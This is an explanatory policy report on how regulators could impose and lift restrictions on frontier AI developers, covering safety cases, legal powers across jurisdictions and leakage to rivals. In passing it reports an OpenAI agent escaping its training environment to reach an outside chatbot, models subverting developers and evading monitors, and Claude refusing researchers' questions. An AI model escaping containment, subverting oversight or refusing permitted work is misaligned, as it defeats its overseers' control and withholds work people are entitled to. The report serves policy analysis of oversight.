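A regulator needs a way to combine these kinds of evidence into a decision. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation use safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because an argument that an agent is safe in a sealed environment doesn't show that it is safe on customers' computers.

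*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems pose no unacceptable risk. Requiring such an explanation before lifting a restriction puts the burden of proof on the company. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the system is still dangerous, but it must say beforehand how much risk is acceptable.

On September 28, 2026, eight days after its agent reached the outside chatbot, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behavior. Its guidelines cover preventing bad behavior in training,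 containing models and monitoring them, and they recommend automatic pauses and records that nobody can alter. They apply only to reinforcement learning, so they would not cover the researchers' use of the agent in the worked plan.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had by November 18 introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI's own advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. Thezvi isn't sure the September proposal would be enough, but thinks it would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out.

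thezvi also lists the four claims that Apollo Research will check inside OpenAI. They are that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A safety case for the coding agent could use similar claims, with a fifth that staff could stop the agent in time.

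The weak point is usually how the claims fit together. Suppose the agent tries something forbidden in one task in 1,000, its environment fails to contain one attempt in 100, and staff fail to stop one escape in ten. With 10,000 tasks a day, the company would expect one uncontrolled escape every 100 days. But this figure assumes that the failures are independent. If the agent made the same number of attempts but acted only after finding a gap in its environment, every attempt would escape, and the company would expect one uncontrolled escape a day. A checker should ask for evidence of independence before accepting the smaller figure.

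A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and that the independent adviser had not done its job properly. The outside checker of an AI safety case should therefore look for flaws that would invalidate it, and the regulator should reward the checker for finding them.

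### Three ways to end a restriction

| Design | Example | If the regulator does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator must lift it | A parent's guarantee of a bank's plan | The restriction continues | Officials have little reason to hurry |
| It expires unless renewed | Emergency powers with an annual renewal | The restriction ends | Renewal can become routine |
| It lifts in stages | The return of Mythos 5 to selected institutions before the public release of Fable 5 | Depends on the rule for each stage | The company may stay on the last stage for years |

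Even if a bank meets its targets, its parent's guarantee expires only after the FDIC notifies the bank that it has stayed adequately capitalized for four quarters, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rule. Keeping a restriction in place until the regulator acts protects the public if the regulator is slow, but it can also prolong the restriction long after most of the reason for it has gone. Critics could say this of Wells Fargo's asset cap by its seventh year.

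An expiry date on a restriction forces the regulator to look at the evidence again, but it doesn't guarantee a serious review. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. In the bank ladder, by contrast, a decision not to seize a failing bank lapses unless the regulator renews it, so inaction leads to seizure rather than to looser restrictions.

Lifting restrictions in stages produces evidence that neither of the other designs can, because the agent does real work while the danger is still limited. But each stage needs a test. Reddie reports that when Commerce Secretary Lutnick let selected institutions use Mythos 5 in June, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place." Another developer could not tell from that phrase what safeguards it would have to build.

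Whether a restriction expires by default should depend on whether the regulator could undo the mistake of lifting it too early. Compute caps and limits on customers could expire after 90 days unless the regulator renewed them with written reasons. Halts and custody of weights should end only when the regulator decides to lift them, because an escaped agent or a stolen model can't be recalled. For those, the regulator should have to answer within 30 days of a complete application, as the FDA does with clinical holds, and a court could order an answer if it didn't. Restrictions can be lifted in stages under either default.

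### Lifting too early and too late

In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was worried about cracks in reactor lids and wanted plants at risk to inspect their lids by the end of the year. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio asked to wait until it refueled in the spring. Agency staff had drafted an order to shut it down, but the commission let it run until mid-February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the cooling water. The agency's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had largely driven the decision.

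AI developers will make similar requests. InfoCom reports that OpenAI says its pause hurt its competitive position and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. A regulator can partly address this concern by using the same exit tests for every developer. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body for safety standards by early 2027, according to thezvi. That body could write useful tests, but companies that might face restrictions shouldn't decide alone what counts as passing.

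Officials can also face pressure to keep a restriction too long. An official who lifts one just before a disaster will get the blame, while few people will notice the harm from lifting it a year late. During the delay, customers go without the model, and the company has less reason to finish its repairs if finishing them won't get the restriction lifted. Officials may also keep a restriction in place to win concessions beyond fixing the original problem. For example, the commitments Anthropic made before the June order ended covered standards for future models as well as the reported bypass.

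For the highest rungs, early release is usually the worse mistake, since a delay costs money and lost research while an escape may be permanent. For a restriction that keeps defenders from using a model to repair their systems, a long delay could do more harm than the model would. Several rules would guard against both mistakes:

- The regulator publishes the exit conditions with the order, or within days in an emergency. It can add a condition only if new evidence justifies it, such as the second software fault that pilots found while the 737 MAX was grounded.
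- The checker reports before the regulator decides. An official who overrules the checker in either direction signs a public explanation.
- Nobody may trade an early release for unrelated concessions.
- The restriction returns automatically if the company fails one of the original conditions within 90 days of its release.

Davis-Besse's restart used some of these ideas. The commission let the plant restart in March 2004, two years after the discovery, once it had worked through a public checklist. The commission also ordered annual outside assessments for the next five years.

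Someone should also review the regulator's decisions. When a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector general must report within six months on why the bank failed and how well the agency supervised it, including the agency's use of the intervention ladder. An AI law could require such a review when serious harm follows the early lifting of a restriction, or when a restriction lasts twice as long as its plan allowed.

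## Who has the legal power to order each measure

A remediation plan works only if the regulator has the legal power to impose the restrictions and keep them in place. As of December 2026, no government clearly has that power for all five rungs.

In the table, "in force" means a law gives officials the power, even if they have never used it on an AI developer. "Claimed" means officials have used a power whose legal basis is disputed. "Proposed" means a published plan or bill would create the power.

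| Rung | US federal government | US states | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute caps | Proposed: wait before new models do AI research | Proposed: California cap on recursive self-improvement | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 2. Access restrictions | Claimed: export licenses for foreign users. In force: excluding a supplier from military contracts | Proposed in California | In force for models on the market | Absent | In force for services to the public |
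| 3. Release bans | Claimed: export order. Proposed: direct power to block | Proposed: California shutdown order | In force for models on the market | Absent | In force for services to the public |
| 4. Monitors, staff and managers | In force only through a settlement or court order | In force only through a settlement or court order | In force for outside experts who test a model; otherwise absent | Absent, except as a condition of some takeovers | Absent as a safety order; state shareholdings give influence |
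| 5. Training halt and custody of weights | Halt proposed; custody absent, apart from narrow defense laws | Halt proposed; custody absent | Absent | In force for emergencies only | Custody in force for emergencies only |

### The European Union

The EU has the clearest power over released models. Its AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and stricter duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk." The Act presumes that a model belongs in the stricter group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can take these steps:

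1. It asks the company for documents and information. A panel of independent scientists can prompt this by sending an alert about a model.
2. If the answers are inadequate, or a systemic risk needs investigation, it tests the model itself or appoints outside experts. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. It can open a "structured dialogue," in which the company may offer commitments. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter.
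4. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the company meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. If the company refuses, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger. The Commission must first share its preliminary findings and hear the company, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

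Under Article 93, the Commission "requests" measures, and the threat of a fine gives companies a reason to comply. A developer with €40 billion in revenue that ignored a recall would risk a fine of at most €1.2 billion, which might be less than the model earns. The conditions are also odd, because a well-designed ladder would set the strictest trigger for the harshest measure. The Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk only if testing has raised "serious and substantiated concern," but a request for a recall only has to meet the general rule that every request must be necessary and appropriate.

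The Act also does not reach the top rung. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and one of its explanatory notes excludes most models that a company uses only internally. The Commission therefore probably could not have halted the training run in which OpenAI's agent reached an outside chatbot.

The Commission does not appear to have published any Article 93 request in its first four months with the power. The nearest European precedent came under a different law, when Italy's data protection authority announced on March 31, 2023 that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it four weeks later after adding privacy notices and an age check.

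### Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute can test developers' models only if they agree to it. Britain's privacy and online safety regulators can act against a chatbot that breaks their rules, but no British law lets an official order a model withdrawn because it could help someone attack a power grid.

In a grave emergency, though, British ministers would have more power over a laboratory than an American president acting without Congress. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make temporary regulations that prohibit activities and allow the requisition or destruction of property. The regulations lapse within about a week unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers have never used these powers, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so using them to halt a training run would be a drastic step.

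China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public. In practice, companies register a model with the internet regulator before launch, and officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The regulator can act quickly. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York, the regulator barred it from registering new users and had app stores remove its app. The ban on new users lasted until January 2023.

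China's 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, leaving the same gap for internal use as the EU's Act. Officials have other ways to influence a laboratory, including small state shareholdings that come with a board seat, like the one in a ByteDance subsidiary. Written law is therefore a poorer guide to what the government could do in China than in the other four jurisdictions.

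### Export controls as a release ban

American officials had no law designed for stopping an AI model, so in June 2026 they used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The closest legal basis is 50 U.S.C. § 4817, which covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. It allows the Commerce Department to impose an interim control by telling a single company that it needs a license, as Lutnick's letter did.

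But section 4817 also requires a process for identifying those technologies, in which the Defense, Energy and State Departments take part and the public can comment. Kessler told Congress that letters like Lutnick's do not need other departments' approval. That is a good answer if the letter rested on an ordinary export regulation, but a weaker one if it relied on section 4817. The letter's warning about foreign military intelligence does resemble an ordinary export regulation. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, noted days after the order that the letter was not public, which made it hard to tell which theory of control the government was applying.

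The government's authority also depends on whether using a model remotely counts as an export. Hoefer explains that export rules assume a transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another. When someone in Paris sends a question to a model in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only text crosses the border. The regulations treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but a user who reads a model's answers learns almost nothing about how the model works.

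The government's best reply is that the answers themselves can be the dangerous item, for example when they contain working attack code, and that rivals can use large numbers of them for distillation. This supports controlling particular answers or large-scale use more than it supports requiring a license for every foreign user.

In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, but it did not become law. Opponents of the June order can argue that the bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered remote access, though Congress sometimes passes laws to settle doubts. The government lifted its order a week after a company sued over it, which left the courts little reason to decide whether existing law covers remote access.

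Hoefer also distinguishes two possible triggers for control. Under an incremental-risk approach, the government acts only if a model lets an adversary do something that other available models don't. Under a capability-based approach, it acts if the model has a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too. The capability test would be far easier to apply, but it could cover nearly every frontier model.

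The trigger could vary by rung. Banning one of five equally capable models from sale achieves little, so a release ban should require evidence that the model adds risk beyond what the others pose. Requirements to protect weights can depend on capability alone, because each poorly guarded model gives thieves another chance to steal that capability.

Export law also gives a company few ways to challenge a decision. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the statute under which courts ordinarily review federal agencies, so a company must argue that officials exceeded their authority or violated the Constitution. Criminal violations carry up to 20 years in prison. A company that receives such a letter will usually comply before contesting it.

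The threat of another letter also pressures developers to join the supposedly voluntary testing program under the June 2 executive order. According to S&P Global, when Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't. But an export letter cannot require safety tests or a monitor, or stop American staff from training a model.

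### The Pentagon's label on Anthropic

The government can also restrict a developer through its own purchasing. The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label on Anthropic bars the company's products from military systems and from contractors' work for the military. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use." Anthropic refused on February 26. Hegseth made his formal finding on March 3, and Anthropic received notice by email the next day. On March 6 the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

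Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. One, section 3252 of title 10, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. On August 27 a federal court in California ruled that the label was invalid under that statute. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. The court permanently blocked the label issued under section 3252.

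The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a product. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the label under that law, two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority did not require hostile intent. It was enough that Anthropic's way of training Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company could not touch the model after delivery. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law to require the same malicious intent as the other statute, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

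The government's evidence included a case in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that lives could be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found that concern reasonable.

The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the statute requires before a supplier can be excluded, but the majority called this a harmless error. In its October 13 petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). On November 18 the government asked the full court to deny the petition (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by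 November 20, but Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The label stays in force in the meantime.

The label restricts access, but it doesn't fit any step of a safety ladder. The Pentagon objected that Claude might refuse an order, so a less cautious model could have avoided the label. The label still shows how far a court may let the government extend a broadly worded security power. The 2018 law appears to be aimed at sabotaged equipment, but the government has used it against a domestic company over a contract term.

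### What the state laws allow

California's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks SB 53, for instance by not following its own published safety framework. The law does not let any official forbid a release. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its internal safety policy, so the state enforces a different document from the one the company treats as its real policy.

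New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the act much closer to SB 53. The Illinois law requires audits but has no such ban either. Anthropic, which supported all three laws, wrote in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a government power to block a dangerous model would go beyond existing law.

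State attorneys general can also use consumer protection laws to ask a judge to order a company to stop an unlawful practice. A judge who found a serious violation could impose a monitor or restrict a product. California's lawsuit against OpenAI might end that way. But the state has to prove a violation, which could take years, so these lawsuits work for repair and punishment but not for emergencies.

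In November, California's government proposed a shutdown order and a cap on recursive self-improvement, which would fill much of this gap but need legislation. The outside verifiers and AI auditors covered by two laws Newsom signed earlier in the year can assess a model but not stop it. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, a proposed ballot initiative would create a commission that could revoke a company's annual certification, delay some increases in a model's capabilities and issue emergency orders.

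A state order could also be challenged for reaching beyond the state's borders. If California ordered a San Francisco company to stop a training run on chips in Texas, the company would argue that one state may not regulate business in another. In 2023 the Supreme Court weakened that argument when it let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, wherever farmers had raised them. But that law governed sales inside California, while a halt would stop work in Texas. An order addressed to executives and engineers in California would be easier to defend.

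### Federal preemption

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so states keep their powers until Congress acts or a court rules against them.

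The companies disagree about when Congress should preempt state AI laws. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposes writing the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then barring the states from regulating the same risks. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that Congress could override the state laws in a day, while the federal tests meant to replace them might take years to develop. Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposal. Amodei's November essay proposes a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further in most areas.

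### Federal proposals

OpenAI's blueprint would require testing by the Commerce Department's center before a model's release. But Khan notes that the center could not block a model, and that a company could launch if the tests missed a deadline. A small agency facing several launches at once would then have little effect on any of them.

Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, would let the government block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. It would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. In an essay also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the system to the FAA's. He would limit the power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons,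 loss of control, and automated research that worsens the other three. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

By November, Amodei wanted the power to cover training as well, through his proposed capability thresholds. This extends the proposal from the third rung of the ladder to the fifth, a training halt. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed private testers would examine the models. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that the government could block a model only through a defined administrative process, a condition that matters for companies' rights.

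Congress has not enacted any of these measures. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported on November 30 that AI legislation had largely stalled. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but Trump could veto what they pass. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas have been coolly received outside his company. Some critics want more regulation. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

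The Trump administration circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organization for frontier developers, but the order has stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The usual comparison is with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them.

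FINRA has power because federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join it. An executive order could not make AI companies join a similar body, so a developer facing a penalty could leave. However, in 2024 the D.C. Circuit blocked FINRA from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government agency that oversees FINRA, had reviewed the decision. A private AI regulator that ordered a training halt would probably need a government agency to confirm the order quickly.

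### Free speech and due process

A developer could argue that an order against its model violates the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. It is harder to argue that the amendment protects model weights, because people can't read them. Courts have only begun to consider whether it protects a model's answers. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide declined, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

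Even if the First Amendment applies, the government can restrict speech for reasons unrelated to its content, as long as the restriction does not go much further than it needs to. The Supreme Court used roughly that test in January 2025 when it upheld the 2024 law on the sale of TikTok. Training halts and caps on compute should pass fairly easily, because they limit an activity regardless of what the model may later write. An order to withdraw a whole model is more vulnerable to challenge if blocking one function would have worked. An order that punished a company for political views in its model's output would almost certainly fail.

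The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to use a fair procedure before it takes away property or liberty. Courts weigh the company's potential loss, the risk of a mistake, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and how urgently the government needs to act. The government must usually give notice and a hearing first. In 1988, however, the Supreme Court upheld the FDIC's suspension of an indicted bank president without a prior hearing, because the law entitled him to one soon afterward and to a decision within 90 days. An emergency halt on training could follow the same pattern, though 90 days would be far too long to wait for a decision on a frontier model.

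### Political use of the power

The main argument against giving officials these powers is that they may use them to reward friends and punish critics. The two supply-chain rulings show how hard that is to prove. On the same facts, the California court found retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that the label followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public advocacy. In a related complaint about the June export order, Representative Gregory Meeks said the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to all.

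In June, Amodei proposed limiting the power to his four dangers and adding protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions." Fixed triggers are the strongest such protection. If a published rule required a release hold for every model that scored above a set threshold on a test, a company singled out for an order could point to a rival with the same score. Bank regulators work under fixed triggers, which also make it harder for them to spare a bank with powerful friends. Hoefer notes that the government already tests frontier models but has no published standard for which results lead to which restrictions.

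Tying a measure to a trigger shifts discretion to whoever measures the model. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the same models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and in such a dispute officials could choose the reading that suited them. Critics on the right worry that a favored company would benefit. Hot Air argues that Amodei's outside evaluators would come from a movement that his company and its investors fund. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* warns of rules that protect established companies from competitors. Anthropic's size thresholds would partly address this complaint by exempting most startups. Assigning evaluators and paying them from a common fund would help further. But a startup that grew past the thresholds would still face tests that its largest rivals had helped to write.

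Court review is a weaker check than it sounds unless Congress writes it into the law. According to Steptoe, the D.C. Circuit asked only whether the secretary's decision in the supply-chain case was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the government's favor because national security was involved. The court ruled almost seven months after the label was applied. The June export order ended after 18 days, too soon for any court to rule on it.

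A law for AI could avoid both problems. It could require the agency to file its evidence with a designated court within three days of an emergency order, under seal if necessary, and the court to rule within two weeks. The judge would decide whether the published trigger had been met, rather than whether officials' concern was reasonable. If the agency skipped a required notice without certifying an emergency, the order would lapse, and no court could excuse the omission as harmless.

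## How restricted work moves to rivals, affiliates and other countries

Even if a regulator has clear legal power over a developer, the work it stops may move to rivals, affiliates or other countries. This is called leakage, and economists usually measure it as the share of the cut that others offset. If an order makes one company cut its activity by 100 units and others respond by adding 33, the leakage is 33 percent.

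### Five routes

| Route | Restrictions most likely to cause it | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers switch to a rival | Access restrictions, release bans | The same tests for rival models with the same abilities |
| Staff leave | Dismissals, long training halts | The same conditions for their new employer |
| A subsidiary or partner trains the model | Compute caps, training halts | Rules that count affiliates' work as the developer's |
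| The developer rents compute abroad | Compute caps, training halts | The same affiliate rules, plus reports from cloud providers |
| A rival trains on the model's answers (distillation) | None; it happens while the model is on sale | Identity checks and limits on bulk use |

Customers can switch to a rival within a day, while the rival needs months to hire a team and train a model. The harm also depends on what moves. If people who used a suspended model to write emails start using a competitor's, the danger doesn't move with them.

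Rivals can distill a developer's model, by training their own models on its answers, before any restriction begins. This can be cheap, since a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $50,000 at $25 per million tokens. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had distilled OpenAI's models. A release ban cuts off the supply of new answers, but during a training halt rivals could keep distilling the developer's existing models.

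### What happened when bank rules tightened

Between 1998 and 2007, Britain's regulator set a separate minimum capital ratio, from 8 to 23 percent of risk-weighted assets, for each British-owned bank and each foreign bank's British subsidiary. Foreign banks' branches in Britain followed their home countries' rules, typically a flat 8 percent. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) used this difference to measure how much lending moved from regulated banks to branches, in a sample of 104 regulated banks and 173 branches.

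The study compared each branch with the regulated banks that lent to the same industries. The regulator set capital requirements mostly according to banks' organization and reporting systems, so a higher requirement was unlikely to be a reaction to how fast a bank was lending. Regulated banks responded to higher requirements by lending less, not by raising capital. For each 1 percent that the requirements cut from these banks' lending growth, the branches' lending grew by about 3 percent.

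But the branches were much smaller, lending an average of £630 million a quarter against £9.5 billion for regulated banks. Adjusted for the branches' size and number, leakage was 3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104), or about a third. Aiyar and colleagues consider this estimate a lower bound, because borrowers could also have turned to lenders abroad or to the bond market.

*Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied* (2014), a follow-up by the same researchers, found no leakage through capital markets. It also found that a branch responded about twice as strongly when the bank facing the higher requirement belonged to the same group. Branches of unrelated banks responded too, so a rule covering only affiliates would have missed part of the leakage.

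Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise of Shadow Banking*, used large US corporate loans from 1993 to 2014 to study who took over lending from banks. Because several banks shared each loan, they could compare how stronger and weaker banks treated the same one. Banks short of capital sold more of their shares of these loans, and lightly regulated lenders such as investment funds bought many of them. When the banks' capital was one standard deviation lower, these lenders' share of a loan was 3.25 percentage points higher, an increase of about a seventh.

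In the 2008 crisis, borrowers found it harder to renew loans funded by these lenders, especially where the lenders' own funding could be withdrawn quickly. Lending had moved to companies less able to withstand a shock, although Irani and colleagues do not claim that the shift was harmful overall. They also cite research on American supervisors' stricter lending guidance, which suggests that the lenders who stepped in may have borrowed the money from the banks. A restricted AI developer could similarly pay a partner to do work that it is barred from doing itself.

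The share of restricted AI work that moves elsewhere could be higher or lower than the one-third for bank lending. Training might move less, because only a few companies can train a frontier model, while many lenders can make an ordinary business loan. Customers' use of models might move more, since they can change models much more easily than borrowers can change banks.

### Whose compute, staff and models count

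Banking law limits dealings within a corporate group. Under the U.S. Code's *Banking affiliates* section, a bank's loans to affiliates, together with certain other transactions, may not exceed 10 percent of the bank's capital stock and surplus for any one affiliate, or 20 percent for all affiliates combined. The bank in the first example, with about $5 million of capital, could have roughly $500,000 in such dealings with one affiliate and $1 million with all of them.

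For AI, the definitions matter more than the percentages. The U.S. Code treats a transaction with anyone as a transaction with an affiliate to the extent that the affiliate benefits, so a bank can't avoid the limit by lending to a stranger who passes the money to the affiliate. The Federal Reserve's rule, in BankersOnline's *Regulation W*, also counts as affiliates companies that the bank sponsors and advises under a contract, even if it owns none of their shares.

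These rules protect a bank from affiliates that might drain it, whereas an AI rule would have to stop work from moving out to affiliates. A test based on who benefits works in both directions. An AI version could say:

- **Compute:** The developer's total includes every chip it owns, rents or pays for, in any country. It also includes chips that someone else uses to train a model for the developer, or with the developer's weights or unpublished methods.
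- **Staff:** Employees, contractors and people on loan to a partner all count. A partner's project that uses them falls under the restriction. People who resign don't count unless the developer funds their new work or has rights to the results.
- **Models:** The restriction covers any model that someone builds from the developer's weights, or trains on its answers with its consent, whatever the new model's name.

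Suppose a developer may use at most 1 million chips and already uses all of them. A foreign partner has 300,000 chips and uses 100,000 of them to train a model whose weights will go to the developer. Those 100,000 chips count toward the developer's total, which rises to 1.1 million and exceeds the cap. The partner's other 200,000 chips, which run its own products, don't count.

A test based only on share ownership would work badly because AI companies are often tied together by contracts and minority stakes. For example, it would make no sense to count every Amazon chip toward a cap on Anthropic just because Amazon has invested in it. If a rival distills a model without permission, that shouldn't count against the developer either, though the developer could have a duty to look for customers who collect the model's answers in bulk. To enforce the rule, the regulator would need a list of partners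 and shared projects before issuing any order.

### How far behind the rivals are

Affiliate rules don't apply to independent rivals, which matter more the sooner they could match the restricted developer. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index combining many benchmark results. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months.

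The open-weight gap is now also a useful indicator of how far China trails the frontier. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observed in February that the open models people had discussed over the previous year all came from China, whereas earlier ones had almost always been Meta's. On Epoch AI's index, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, compared with 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. The margins of error overlap, so a five-month lag is a rough figure. Amodei estimates 6 to 12 months.

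Other measures suggest longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models lag by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that the outside services hosting open models for private tests may run them poorly, which would exaggerate the gap.

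All these figures compare only released models. Developers also have stronger models in-house, such as the three unreleased Anthropic models that METR reviewed, so the leaders are probably further ahead than the public data show.

### Holding back the leader for six months

Suppose a regulator halts the leading developer's training for six months. The developer's nearest rival is four months behind and continues at its usual pace. The table shows each company's position in months of progress, relative to where the leader stood on the day of the order.

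| Month | Leader | Rival | Frontier | Frontier without the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

The six-month halt delays the frontier by only four months, because the rival takes the lead after four. In general, the delay equals the length of the halt or the size of the lead, whichever is shorter. Extending this halt to a year would not delay the frontier any further, but it would put the leader eight months behind the rival.

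The order's effect on safety depends on the rival. Suppose the leader would have had four serious incidents in those 12 months. With the order, it has none while its training is halted, and the rival leads from month 4. If the rival has two serious incidents a year, we would expect 1.3 in the remaining eight months. If it has eight a year, we would expect 5.3, which is more than the four expected if the regulator had done nothing. A regulator should therefore check the runner-up's safety record before restricting the leader.

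The rival may also depend on the leader's model. If a third of the rival's speed comes from distilling that model and the regulator withdraws the model as well, the rival needs six months to catch up instead of four. The halt then delays the frontier by the full six months.

### Whether leakage defeats restrictions on one company

The argument against restricting a single developer has four premises:

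1. Other companies can do the work that the restricted company has to stop.
2. They can do it soon.
3. No rule prevents them.
4. The work is at least as dangerous in their hands.

If all four are true, the order costs the company its position and leaves the public no safer.

The first premise often fails, because many dangers are specific to one company. If hundreds of employees can copy a developer's weights, cutting off their access removes that weakness, and no rival acquires it when customers switch. The same is true of an agent that keeps escaping its training environment. The premise is much stronger for a general ability that several models share, such as finding software flaws.

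Leakage also has to be nearly complete to defeat a restriction. Aiyar and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the reduction in lending in Britain remained after leakage. Even in the six-month example, where the rival takes over the lead completely, the order provides four months. That would be enough time to repair a monitoring system, but probably not to solve a basic problem in how models behave.

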